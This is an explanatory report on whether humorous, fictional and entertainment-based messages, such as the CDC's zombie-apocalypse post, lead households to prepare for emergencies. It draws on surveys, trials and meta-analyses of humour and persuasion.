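# Whether Playful and Pop-Culture Messages Make People Prepare for Emergencies

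## What preparedness is and how playful messages are meant to improve it

Governments ask households to prepare for floods, storms, power cuts and other emergencies because outside help may take days to arrive. Many people do little about it. Some agencies have therefore put the advice into jokes, cartoons, songs, games and monster stories, hoping to reach people who would ignore a leaflet. But millions of people can watch a video about emergency supplies and still have no water stored a month later, so the number of viewers doesn't show whether anyone is better prepared.

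Preparedness behaviour is anything a person does before an emergency to reduce its harm. Most of it is ordinary, such as storing water and food that needs no cooking, testing the smoke alarm, copying phone numbers onto paper, finding out how to shut off the gas, or agreeing where to meet if people can't get home. The British government told households in October 2026 to be self-sufficient for three days, according to The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026). In the National Emergency Management Agency's *When disaster strikes, will your household have a plan?* (2026), Dave Gawn, who heads the New Zealand agency, advises people to "plan now, shop later", saying that a plan is free and matters more than supplies.

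### The forms of playful framing

Playful framing means presenting a real hazard through humour, fiction, popular culture, music or a game. These are quite different techniques.

Humorous messages address a real hazard in a lighter tone. *The Promotion of ‘Grab Bags’ as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* (Pickering, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) describes a local emergency team in the English Midlands that uses a cartoon family based on crash test dummies to promote "grab bags", which hold essentials for leaving home in a hurry or sitting out a disaster. Other messages replace the real hazard with a fictional one but keep the same advice, as when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told people how to prepare for zombies. Messages that use a celebrity or a song keep both the hazard and the advice, and change only the messenger or the medium.

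A serious game is a complete game designed mainly to teach, train or change behaviour. One in which the player has to get a family through a flood, for example, gives people practice at making decisions. Gamification adds individual game elements to something that isn't a game, such as points in an app for testing a smoke alarm. These points only reward people for doing a chore.

Cartoons can also make instructions easier to understand. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency uses drawings in its survival handbook partly so that people who read little or no Japanese can follow it. If such a handbook worked, it might be because of the pictures rather than the light tone. Other playful material promotes specific actions. FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, and the American Red Cross use an activity book called "Prepare with Pedro" to encourage children to help their families build a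 kit and make a plan.

Funny messages might plausibly help with two problems reported in the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), which covered 10,791 adults recruited from online panels. Of these adults, 69% said they had seen or heard no advice on preparing in the past year, and 19% said they avoided thinking about emergencies because it was stressful or worrying. However, psychologists dispute how humour persuades, and it carries a risk of trivialisation, the lowering of a hazard's perceived seriousness by the way it is presented. Respondents also named practical obstacles that humour does not remove: 29% cited lack of money, 25% didn't want supplies to go out of date, and 18% had no space to store them.

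### From seeing a message to being safer

A chain of outcomes connects the message to a family that comes through a flood unharmed: reach, recall, knowledge, risk perception, self-efficacy, intention, immediate action, verified action at home and reduced harm. Researchers can measure success by any of these outcomes, and the early ones are much cheaper to measure.

Reach is the number of people exposed to a message, or the number of views it receives. Canada's Get Prepared website had drawn 3 million visits when Pickering and colleagues wrote about it, but one person can visit more than once, and a visit count doesn't measure what people remember. The Cabinet Office measured recall and found that 23% of British adults remembered seeing or hearing advice on preparing in the past year. People can remember getting advice without knowing what to do. As for knowledge, 59% said they knew how to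 turn off their water, electricity or gas.

Researchers ask about risk perception separately because people can know where the stopcock is and still think they will never need it. In the same survey, 35% thought a power cut of three days or more was likely to hit their area within two years. Perceived risk is a poor guide to action. The share who thought war was likely to affect their local area rose from 19% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, while the share with a household emergency plan rose only from 13% to 14%. Similarly, *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready* (2026), by University of Leeds researchers, reports that across countries, people who have had bad experiences of weather see more risk but don't consistently feel better prepared or turn out to be.

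Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a protective action. In the British sample, 61% agreed they were capable of preparing, more than four times the share with a plan. The next step is intention, a person's stated plan to act. While 71% said they would be willing to help their neighbourhood recover from a disaster, only 8% belonged to a group that does this kind of work. The two questions don't match exactly, since people can help without joining a group, but the gap is large.

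The next effect is immediate action, which retailers can measure through sales. Britain's government launched a campaign called Be Ready on 22 October 2026. In the ten days that followed, bottled water sales were 67% higher and hand sanitiser sales 83% higher than in the same days of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Shoppers Buy More Emergency Supplies After Readiness Campaign* (2026). Ma (2026), in *British households are hoarding emergency supplies and more than $900 million*, reports that supermarkets credited the campaign with higher sales of long-life food too. The campaign probably caused a good part of these large increases, but other differences between the two autumns could also have affected the figures. Buyers may also have drunk the water within a couple of months instead of keeping it for an emergency.

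Verified action at home means that somebody has checked what people did, by a visit or a photograph, or at least by asking a question that requires a precise answer. When the Cabinet Office gave people a list of supplies, 37% ticked bottled water for three days, which the list defined as at least 9 litres per person. When the same people had to state how many litres they had, only 4% had enough for their household, and 82% had less than a day's supply. Even the litres are self-reported, so a home visit might lower the 4% further.

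Reduced harm, the purpose of preparing, comes last. In one example that Pickering and colleagues mention, a Nepali woman's packed bag helped her family after the April 2015 earthquake. A single case can't show how often a bag makes a difference.

Gains early in the chain can also shrink by the end. Recall of advice in Britain rose from 19% in 2025 to 23% in 2026, but among people who remembered the advice and where they had met it, the share who said they had acted on it fell from 63% to 56%. Multiplying the two shares gives roughly 12 adults in 100 who acted in 2025 and 13 in 100 in 2026, so an agency that tracked only recall would have missed how little action increased.

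### How to read a trial

Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether a playful message had any effect. Suppose a council wants to know whether a funny video works better than its ordinary leaflet. It randomly assigns 200 households to get the video and 200 to get the leaflet. A month later, inspectors find three days' water in 50 of the video homes (25%) and 40 of the leaflet homes (20%).

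The leaflet homes are the control group, a comparison group that receives no message, an unrelated one or the ordinary one. Suppose 15% of homes in each group had the water beforehand. Without a control group, the council would see a rise from 15% to 25% and credit the video with all ten points. But the leaflet homes rose by five points, so the video's advantage over the leaflet is five points. The choice of control also matters. Compared with households that got nothing, the video might look good simply because it contained advice, even if the fun added nothing.

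The five-point difference is an estimate, since another 400 households would have given a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25 × 0.75/200 + 0.20 × 0.80/200), or about 4.2 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −3 to +13 points. The video may be much better than the leaflet, or slightly worse. With 4,000 households and the same percentages, the range would shrink to about 2 to 8 points, and the council could be fairly confident that the video was better.

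An effect size is a standardised measure of how large a difference or association is, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. The most common one for differences is d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the spread of individual answers). If the video group averages 5.0 on a seven-point intention scale, the leaflet group averages 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 1.0/1.5, or about 0.67. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

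### The gap between intention and behaviour

If that council achieved a d of 0.67 on intentions, it should expect a smaller change in what people do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions, and their later behaviour was compared with a control group's. On average, intentions changed by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, a little over half as much. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored above about 75% of the control group on intentions and about 64% on behaviour, where 50% would mean no effect. The difference between what people say they will do and what they later do is called the intention-behaviour gap.

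Older evidence made intentions look more powerful. Prestwich (2015) describes a 2002 synthesis by Sheeran of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, in which intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour, a correlation of 0.53, which is large by the standards of psychology. But these studies followed people without intervening. Someone who restocks the emergency cupboard every winter both intends to do it and does it, and the habit may explain both. Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that a variable can predict behaviour well without showing how much behaviour will change when an experimenter changes that variable.

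McDermott (2016) notes that a later meta-analysis, by Rhodes and Dickau in 2012, contrasts with the 0.36 figure. The 47 experiments also covered many kinds of behaviour, so it's uncertain how well their average applies to preparing for a disaster that may never come. The effect may be weaker there, because preparing has no deadline and people can always put off storing water until next week. When a trial of a playful message ends with a questionnaire about plans, it is therefore reasonable to expect a smaller change in what people do, and very little change if the message only slightly affected their intentions.

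### How prepared households are

In the Cabinet Office survey, 13% of British adults felt their household was largely or totally prepared, 33% felt moderately prepared, and 50% slightly or not at all. Only 19% had a grab bag ready and 12% had agreed a meeting point. Smoke detectors (78%) and three days of food that needs no cooking (60%) were much more common. The fieldwork ended in May 2026, before the Be Ready campaign. By November, three in ten Britons had an emergency stockpile and almost a quarter had bought items for one in the past month, according to YouGov's *Three in ten Britons have an emergency stockpile*.

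New Zealand's National Emergency Management Agency reported in September 2026 that preparedness there was at a five-year high, but that more than half of people had done nothing to prepare in the past year. Yet 89% thought it important for their household to be self-sufficient for several days. FIU's *2025 Annual Hurricane Preparedness and Mitigation Poll Report* (2025) found that in Florida, where hurricanes are common, 62.1% of residents were very certain they had the information they needed, but only 37.3% said their homes were already prepared.

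National preparedness figures look better for the United States than for Britain. In FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey* (2024), 51% of adults believed they were prepared and 57% had taken three or more preparedness actions. Risk and Resilience Hub's *Are Americans Prepared for Disasters?* reports that, in the same survey, 48% had assembled or updated supplies and 37% had made a plan.

It is hard to say how much of the difference is real, because the figures depend heavily on wording. *Attitudes, Motivators, and Barriers to Emergency Preparedness Using the 2016 Styles Survey* (Kruger, Chen and colleagues, 2018) put the prepared share of American adults at 40.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38.1 to 42.0, but this included everyone who felt "somewhat" prepared. Britain's 13% rises to about 46% if it includes the moderately prepared. Estimates of how many people have emergency plans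 also vary. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that a third of people in the UK have a plan known to everyone over ten in the household, while the government's own survey put the figure at 14%. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for loosely worded questions or people who wrongly think they have three days' water.

### Whether emergency kits help

All of this assumes that the recommended actions reduce harm, but there is little evidence that the most popular one, keeping a grab bag, does. Pickering and colleagues reviewed 31 publications on grab bags from 2006 to 2016. In 22, researchers used owning a bag as a measure of preparedness. Only two dealt explicitly with whether the bags work. One was a review by Heagele, who found a lack of empirical evidence, and the other contained the Nepali woman's testimony.

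The main argument for the bags is that emergency services may not reach everyone in the first 72 hours. That is reasonable, and no trial is needed to show that people without running water need something to drink, but it doesn't settle what belongs in the bag. Perman and colleagues compared 71 American lists and judged that the long ones could overwhelm people and the short ones could leave them without things they needed. Medicines are also hard to pack in advance because they expire and some need storage at the right temperature.

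Pickering and colleagues still recommend that agencies keep promoting the bags, on the precautionary principle that a lack of proof is no reason to withhold a cheap protection. Their team includes officials from governments that promote the bags, and they are open about supporting the strategy. They searched only two databases and Google for publications in English, so they may have missed relevant studies. Their recommendation seems right for water and a torch, which cost little and have an obvious use. It is weaker for a long shopping list, given how many households say they can't afford to prepare. A campaign that doubled the number of packed bags would have changed behaviour, but nobody could yet say how much it had reduced harm.

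## How humour and entertainment persuade, and where they fail

Storing water takes the same effort whether the advice comes in a leaflet or a cartoon, so humour can change what people do only by changing whether they notice the advice, how they feel about it, or what they believe about the hazard and themselves. Researchers have run few randomised trials of playful disaster messages (exceptions include a zombie-themed message and songs in the Caribbean), so most of the evidence on these effects comes from advertising and health campaigns. Applying it to floods and power cuts means assuming that people react to jokes about emergency kits much as they do to jokes about vaccines.

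### How a joke could help

People notice funny messages. *Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes eye-tracking research in which people looked longer and more often at health messages that contained humour. Schiro's 2016 University of Colorado dissertation, *Using Humor to "Sell" Good Life Choices*, makes the same point about advertising, citing a 2009 meta-analysis by Eisend. The extra attention could be valuable in a country like Britain, where most adults recall no recent advice on preparing for emergencies.

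People also tend to like funny advertisements, and they argue less with advertisements they like. But in Eisend's data, humour raised liking for the advertisement about twice as much as liking for the brand, so a family might enjoy a cartoon about emergency kits but like the idea of owning one only slightly more.

People who like a message may pass it on. Social Science Space reports a survey of 594 college students about "Avoid the Stork", a campaign against unplanned pregnancy. Both exposure to the campaign and the campaign's humour predicted whether students talked about it or showed it to others. A single survey can't show that the humour caused the sharing, but studies of social media also link humour to engagement. *Humor in Social Media Health Communication* (Hu, Ngai and Koon, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of health messages by professionals and institutions. Of the 19 that looked at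 engagement, such as views, likes and shares, 18 found more of it for humorous messages. The exception was a study of YouTube videos about depression and anxiety from 65 health organisations, in which humour was associated with fewer likes.

Humour might also make people less resistant to instructions. Psychologists use the term reactance for the anger and hostile thoughts people have when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) reports an experiment from April 2021 with 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against Covid-19. Each saw a mock Twitter post from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), worded either politely or as a command. Half the posts included a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child needn't worry about what was in the vaccine.

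The joke did not soften the command. It lowered reactance by 0.17 on a standardised scale by amusing people, but raised it by 0.33 in some other way, whether or not they were amused. The net effect was a rise of 0.16, so this particular joke probably did more harm than good. Even the 0.17 reduction is doubtful, because people who already liked vaccines may have found the joke funnier.

A lighter tone could help people face something frightening. Liu and Chen (2024), in *Funny Enough*, cite an experiment in which people with a spider phobia became less anxious when they learned to see touching a spider in a humorous way. They also describe a 2016 experiment by Nabi in which humour reduced anxiety about cancer self-examination. Lower anxiety went with more favourable attitudes, but humour didn't strengthen people's intention to examine themselves.

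Greater self-efficacy is the least convincing of the proposed benefits. Liu and Chen suggest that people in a better mood may feel more capable, but they also cite a study in which humour had no significant effect on perceived efficacy. This isn't surprising, because a joke about a stopcock doesn't show people how to turn it. A story can demonstrate how, and a game can let players practise.

### How it could backfire

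Jokes can trivialise a hazard because of what makes them funny. According to the benign-violation theory, which Schiro reviews, people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. Schiro's example is a video of cats knocking over toddlers, which would stop being funny if the cats hurt anyone. An agency warning about floods needs people to believe the harm is real, so the funnier the joke, the more it may undermine the warning.

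People may also discount the message, treating the joke as a sign that they needn't take the contents seriously. Schiro cites research by Nabi and colleagues in which people dismissed comic treatments of the news as "just a joke", and a study in which people who complained humorously got less sympathy and redress than people who complained seriously. Discounting differs from trivialisation because someone can still think floods are terrible while deciding that this advice isn't meant seriously.

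Humour can also reduce the sender's credibility, as Eisend's meta-analysis found for advertisers. Credibility matters more for an emergency agency than for a soft drink company, because the agency may later need people to believe an evacuation order. Hu and colleagues warn that when a message needs careful thought, people may pay attention only to the entertaining part. In one focus group study they describe, social media users wanted funny posts to include a way to get more information, such as further pages to swipe through.

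A joke can amuse people and still put them off the product. McGraw, who studies humour at the University of Colorado, describes an experiment with a real advertisement in which a cartoon lime urinates into a glass of cola. Participants found it hilarious but disgusting, and then preferred tea, juice or water to the cola. In *When Does Humorous Marketing Hurt Brands?*, Warren and McGraw (2016) found that humour is more likely to hurt a brand when the joke is highly threatening or makes fun of one part of the population. A campaign that mocks unprepared people may therefore put off the people it wants to persuade.

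### When less fear helps and when it hurts

Humour can reduce fear, which can be a benefit or a danger. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which humorous CDC tweets about social distancing produced less fear and guilt than fear-based ones. In that study, people who felt less fear and guilt also saw Covid-19 as less serious and less likely to affect them. Whether less fear is good or bad depends on how frightened people already were and whether they thought they could do anything about the threat.

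Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) is the standard account of how perceived threat and perceived efficacy combine. Perceived threat consists of severity (how bad a flood would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to reach your house). Perceived efficacy consists of response efficacy (the belief that the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (the belief that you can carry it out).

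According to the model, people judge the threat first. If it seems minor, they ignore the message without considering the advice. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge their efficacy. When they judge it to be higher than the threat, they try to control the danger, for instance by packing a bag. When they judge it to be lower, they try to control the fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or getting angry with whoever raised it.

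A numerical example shows how a joke could affect whether people act. Suppose people rate threat and efficacy from 1 to 7, ignore any threat below 3, and otherwise act only if efficacy exceeds threat. Suppose also that a joke lowers perceived threat by two points and doesn't change efficacy. These numbers are invented, but the joke's assumed effects are consistent with a study by Yoon, cited by Liu and Chen, in which humour lowered perceived threat and had no significant effect on efficacy.

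Suppose a woman rates the threat at 6 and her efficacy at 5. She is too frightened to think about floods, but the joke lowers her threat rating to 4 and she packs a bag. Her neighbour has the same efficacy but rates the threat at 4, and would have packed a bag without the joke. It lowers his rating to 2, so he forgets about the threat. A third person, with a threat rating of 7 and an efficacy of 2, is still too frightened after the joke and needs clear instructions or practical help. Reducing fear does not help someone who already rates the threat at 2, so the joke can help them only by winning their attention or goodwill.

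The derivation assumes that fear backfires when efficacy is low, which researchers dispute. Liu and Chen note that Witte and Allen's 2000 meta-analysis proposed a revised model in which threat and efficacy each add to persuasion independently. If that model is right, nobody is too frightened to be persuaded, and any joke that lowers perceived threat makes the message less persuasive unless greater attention or liking makes up for it.

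Liu and Chen tested humour under both conditions. They randomly assigned 480 Chinese women aged 20 to 50 to see one of eight online posters encouraging breast self-examination, with 60 women per poster. The posters presented breast cancer as a high or low threat, gave strong or weak reasons to believe that self-examination works and is easy to do, and either did or didn't include a joke. The joke was a cartoon of a figure squeezing what looks like a spot on a painted body but is really a nipple, captioned "Are you obsessed with the right point?" The women then rated their intention to examine themselves from 1 to 7.

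| Poster | With joke | Without joke | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threat, low efficacy | 4.72 | 3.70 | +1.02 |
| Low threat, high efficacy | 5.11 | 5.72 | −0.61 |
| High threat, low efficacy | 5.11 | 4.88 | +0.23 |
| High threat, high efficacy | 5.71 | 5.73 | −0.02 |

(Liu and Chen print 4.27 for the first figure, but their own totals require 4.72, so two digits have probably changed places.)

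The joke made no significant difference on average across the posters, with mean scores of 5.16 with it and 5.01 without. It helped when the poster made a weak case for efficacy (4.92 against 4.29) and hurt when the case was strong (5.41 against 5.73). The poster with high threat and high efficacy did just as well without the joke, so the data give no reason to add one to it, although Liu and Chen conclude that messages combining high threat, high efficacy and humour are the most persuasive.

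The pattern only partly fits the model. Relief from fear should have helped the high-threat, low-efficacy group most, but the gain there was 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.7. The large gain came where the threat was low and there was little fear to relieve. Perhaps the joke livened up a poster that gave women little reason to act. The loss in the low-threat, high-efficacy group makes more sense, since a joke could easily turn mild concern into none, as it did for the neighbour.

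Liu and Chen tested one joke about one medical check and measured intentions minutes after the women saw it. They also made every woman view the poster for at least 30 seconds, which removed most of a joke's advantage in attracting attention. Still, the joke's weaker result should worry emergency planners. Most British adults feel capable of preparing and only a minority expect a long power cut in their area, so many probably combine a low sense of threat with fairly high efficacy. A joke is better suited to people who avoid thinking about emergencies because it is stressful.

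### Tests of trivialisation

McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015), in *Not a Problem*, tested directly whether humour trivialises a problem. In their first study, which used matched pairs of humorous and non-humorous public service announcements, people judged the social issue less important to solve after watching the humorous version. The second study, with a non-profit that teaches young adults about sexual health, measured behaviour. People searched less for health information after humorous announcements than after a serious one.

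The second study probably grew out of a project that McGraw describes doing with the National Campaign to Prevent Teen and Unplanned Pregnancy. In the organisation's original video, a spokesman loses his temper while reading out statistics about birth control. McGraw worried that it mocked the people it was meant to reach, and helped produce a serious version and two gentler ones, which teased a crew member or the audience. If the experiment used these videos, even friendly humour had a drawback.

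Such an experiment compares people who have all watched a video, but outside the laboratory a funny video may attract a bigger audience than a serious one. McGraw and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reach and effect. Suppose 10% of viewers look for more information after a serious video and 8% after a funny one. The funny video then needs 25% more viewers to get the same number of people to look, which isn't much if people share it widely. If only 2% looked after the funny video, it would need five times as many viewers as the serious one.

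Schiro followed this up with four studies, counting people as persuaded if they saw the problem as more serious, intended to act or did act. One compared funny and serious advertisements about texting while driving that showed a tombstone. Another tried to hold constant how much people liked the advertisement, to isolate the other effects of humour. Across the four studies, humour trivialised the message even when people didn't find the joke funny. People also liked funnier advertisements more, and they found well-liked advertisements more persuasive. When an advertisement was very funny, this liking could offset the trivialisation.

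Humorous advertisements were neither more nor less persuasive overall than non-humorous ones. Schiro still thinks they may be worthwhile because they can reach more people. That seems fair for a video that competes for viewers online. But wider reach adds little for a leaflet that goes to every household anyway, and a failed joke there would trivialise the subject without winning any liking from readers.

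### The average effect of humour

Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, pooled 89 studies and found that humour had a weak positive effect on persuasion. The correlation between receiving the humorous version and being persuaded was r = .13, where zero would mean no effect. The figure was smaller for outcomes closer to action, falling from .23 for knowledge to .12 for attitudes and .09 for intentions.

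Converting r to d makes these results easier to compare with others. With two groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so an r of .09 becomes a d of about 0.18, slightly below what researchers conventionally call small. The average person who got the funny version had a stronger intention than about 57% of those who got the other version. With an effect of this size, if 20% of people firmly intended to store water after reading a serious message, about 25% would after a funny one.

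The change in behaviour is probably smaller still. If it were a little over half as large, as in Webb and Sheeran's experiments, d would fall to about 0.10, and the share of households storing water would rise from 20% to about 23%. That's only a rough guess, but the gain would be well worth having in a national campaign if the humour added little to the cost. Humour has a larger effect on knowledge (d is about 0.47), so it looks much more useful for teaching people what to do than for getting them to do it.

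Walter and colleagues also found an inverted-U relationship between humour and persuasion, in which moderately funny messages persuaded more than mild or very funny ones. The likely reason is that a weak joke earns no attention or goodwill, while people remember a very funny one instead of the advice. Schiro's studies don't fit this pattern neatly, because the funniest advertisements in them were the ones that made up for trivialisation. Studies differ in their topics and audiences as well as their jokes, so an agency can't use a curve drawn across them to decide how funny to be, but the curve is a reason to check whether viewers remember the instruction as well as the joke.

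Some researchers predicted a sleeper effect, in which a humorous message becomes more persuasive over time, perhaps because people forget that it was a joke and remember the content. Walter and colleagues found no support for this effect. If an agency's funny video produces no immediate change, the agency therefore has little reason to expect one later.

The newer reviews also find little evidence that humour changes behaviour. Hu and colleagues write that direct effects of humour on health behaviour were rare, and name two studies that found them. But one of these measured intentions to look for more information and the other measured willingness to buy healthy food, so neither measured actual behaviour.

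### Stories with a lesson

Entertainment-education puts advice into a drama, soap opera, photo comic or other popular format, often without jokes. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) pooled 39 controlled studies on health. The effect sizes, which can be read in the same way as d, were 0.48 for knowledge, 0.40 for self-efficacy, 0.18 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.16 for behaviour.

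The figures for knowledge and intentions are almost the same as those for humour. The self-efficacy figure is more interesting, because efficacy has a large role in the extended parallel process model and humour doesn't seem to raise it. Doré and colleagues suggest that people gain confidence by watching a character do something, and a drama could easily show a family preparing for a flood.

These numbers likely overstate how well entertainment works. The effect on knowledge falls to 0.20 and is no longer significant when the analysis includes an omitted study with an extreme result. Doré and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with disappointing results to stay unpublished. Only four of the 39 studies used objective measures, so most of the evidence on behaviour comes from what people said they had done.

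The size of the effect depended on the control group. On an index combining all the persuasive outcomes, the effect was 0.60 when the control group received nothing or was on a waiting list, but 0.19 when it received something else, such as plain information. An agency choosing between a drama and a leaflet should expect an effect closer to 0.19.

The combined effect also varied by topic: it was 0.32 for preventing illness, 0.15 for detecting it and about zero for giving up a harmful habit. Preparing for emergencies looks most like prevention, which is encouraging. But when Doré and colleagues grouped the studies differently, those on avoiding risks, such as smoking, showed no clear effect (0.09). They suggest that people may find entertainment unsuitable for threatening subjects. Messages about household emergencies could be threatening or not, depending on whether they are about a torch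 or about drowning.

### Which audiences respond

Supporters of a cause usually find its jokes funnier. *Understanding the many uses of humor* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes research by Nicholas Carcioppolo at the University of Miami, who showed people social media posts on several subjects, including flu vaccination and an invented brand of coffee. Some posts mocked people who didn't follow the advice, some used friendly humour and some had no joke. Carcioppolo grouped participants by whether they favoured the behaviour and whether that view came from their deeper values.

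People who opposed the behaviour because of their values saw the least humour in the posts, could take mockery as a personal attack and were the hardest to persuade. Those who favoured it because of their values saw the most humour, but might well have done it without any message. Carcioppolo recommends focusing on people whose views don't rest on their values. Some are mildly opposed and may give in to social pressure, while others think the behaviour is a good idea but haven't yet acted.

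Many people who haven't prepared for emergencies seem to belong to the last group, like the New Zealanders who value self-sufficiency but have done nothing about it. They already think preparation is sensible, so a friendly joke with one specific task attached might be enough to get them to act. Carcioppolo also found that people who saw more humour in a post had stronger intentions, but this may be mostly because supporters enjoy jokes that favour their side.

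*Health Message Outcomes of Humor Appeals* (2026), a systematic review of 62 experiments, finds humour particularly useful for people who lack the motivation or ability to take in a health message. It advises caution with young people and parents, and with severe risks or conditions that affect vulnerable groups. Agencies often use humour to reach young people, but in one focus group that Hu and colleagues describe, Australian teenage girls called humorous messages about exercise "uncool" and thought the senders were trying too hard.

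Hu and colleagues also report that humour worked better in less severe crises, which suggests that an agency might joke about checking torch batteries in a quiet month and stop when a storm is on its way. In their study, humour also worked better among people with lower perceived efficacy, which agrees with Liu and Chen's experiment. Walter and colleagues add that humour related to the message works better for people who already care about the subject. A joke about having a cupboard full of tins but no tin opener is related in this way, because it makes people think about something they need.

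### Why the average doesn't predict the next campaign

An agency can't count on a small benefit from adding a mild, friendly, relevant joke, as O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) show in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of choices that message writers face, such as whether to use humour, tell a story or stress a threat. For humour, they used 58 effects from Walter and colleagues' data, covering 10,398 people. The average effect was r = .119 (95% confidence interval .060 to .178), so humour almost certainly helps on average in studies like these.

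But the confidence interval describes only the average effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new, similar message should fall 95% of the time. It runs from −.300 to .500, or from a d of about −0.6 to one of about 1.2, so humour could make the next message much more persuasive or considerably less. If the effects follow a bell curve, humour would make roughly three new messages in ten less persuasive.

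Humour is typical in this respect. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative effects. Narrowing the results to one kind of audience or message hardly helped, as O'Keefe and Hoeken found that 97% of those intervals still included both. Advice about which audiences enjoy which jokes therefore deserves less confidence than it usually gets, and so does the pattern in Liu and Chen's single experiment. These results don't mean that the messages fail, since a serious leaflet and a funny one could both work well and differ little from each other.

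Some approaches are less likely to backfire than humour. Messages that did more to convince people they could carry out the advice (self-efficacy) had an average advantage of r = .199, and those that did more to convince them it would work had one of .198. By the same bell-curve calculation, stressing self-efficacy would backfire about one time in ten. An agency with limited time should therefore get the instructions right, for example by showing people where the stopcock is and which way it turns, before considering a joke.

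An agency that wants to use a joke should first test the message with and without the joke on the people the agency hopes to reach. A trial needs nearly 1,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as humour's average effect on intentions. The median study in the meta-analyses that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed had 161 participants.

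## What popular safety campaigns recorded

The best-known playful safety campaigns reached millions of people, while a typical experiment on humour has a few hundred participants. But the agencies ran the campaigns without a comparison group, and mostly counted views, clicks and news stories instead of measuring what people did.

### The CDC's zombie apocalypse

After the earthquake and tsunami in Japan in March 2011, the CDC's preparedness office asked people on social media what emergencies they were prepared for. Most named ordinary ones such as floods and hurricanes, but some said zombies, according to *Going Viral*, a conference summary by Silver, one of the campaign's organisers. Dave Daigle, a communications specialist at the agency, told the Los Angeles Times (2011) that Twitter traffic had jumped after someone asked whether radiation could set off a zombie attack. Daigle worried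 that the CDC repeated the same hurricane message every year without knowing how many people it engaged. He suggested zombies to Ali Khan, the head of the preparedness office, who approved the idea immediately and wrote the post himself.

*Preparedness 101* (Khan, 2011), published on 16 May, began with a short history of zombies in film and folklore and then gave the usual advice for hurricanes. It told readers to store a gallon of water per person per day, along with food, medicines, a battery radio and copies of important documents. It also advised them to choose two meeting places, list their emergency contacts and plan several routes out of town. Khan noted that a first aid kit wouldn't save anyone from a zombie bite but would be useful for cuts after a tornado.

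Silver's three objectives were to raise awareness of preparedness, attract new audiences and keep costs down by reusing existing material. All three could be met without anyone packing a kit. However, *Zombie Apocalypse* (Kruvand and Bryant, 2015) includes getting young people to make a kit and a plan among the agency's goals. The campaign clearly met Silver's objectives for attention and cost, but it is much harder to say whether it led young people to make kits and plans.

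Khan's posts usually drew 1,000 to 3,000 views a week, but the zombie post had 963,000 by the Friday, according to the Associated Press' *CDC's 'zombie apocalypse' advice an Internet hit* (2011). The National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015) gives 2,324,517 views for the first week. A year later the post was still getting about 160,000 views a month. Silver puts the campaign's cost at $87, which presumably leaves out salaries.

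Silver also reports 3.6 billion "impressions" from more than 3,000 articles and broadcasts, an average of more than a million per story. The total is equal to about half of the world's population in 2011. Such totals are usually the sum of every outlet's whole audience, so they include people who never noticed the item and count people who followed several outlets more than once.

It isn't clear how many readers went on to the CDC's serious advice. The summary gives 3.9 million page views for the agency's emergency website in three weeks, but Silver's 2012 slides, also titled *Going Viral*, give 140,000 for about the same period. If the slides are right, the emergency site had about six views for every 100 views of the blog post. The larger figure may include views of the zombie post, because the CDC also put a copy on the emergency site.

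The CDC therefore measured reach and online engagement. The Associated Press reported that the agency also planned a follow-up survey to find out whether readers had made kits. Neither of Silver's accounts contains results from such a survey, or any figures on recall, knowledge or intentions. The nearest evidence in them is an analysis of 1,085 comments that included "behaviour" as a category. CDC staff told Janisch, in *Social media to die for*, that some commenters said they were going to make a kit. But the analysis included only about one comment for every 2,000 views in the first week, and nobody checked whether the commenters did what they said.

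Still, the zombie post's reach may have outweighed any weaker effect on each reader. It had nearly 800 times as many views in its first week as one of Khan's posts gets in a good week. Even if each view had been only a tenth as likely to lead to a kit, the post would have produced almost 80 times as many kits. In an experiment with students, described by the National Communication Association, the zombie post led to weaker intentions to prepare than the same text about natural disasters. That doesn't mean it was worse than reading nothing, which was probably the alternative for most of its audience.

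The CDC later produced posters, T-shirts, lesson plans and a graphic novella with a checklist at the end, and ran a video contest. Almost 400 emergency managers joined a FEMA webinar about the zombie approach in September 2012, according to ABC News' *Government Zombie Promos Are Spreading* (2012). A speaker from the Kansas emergency agency had tried zombie T-shirts at the state fair and found that people finally paid attention when the conversation turned to disasters.

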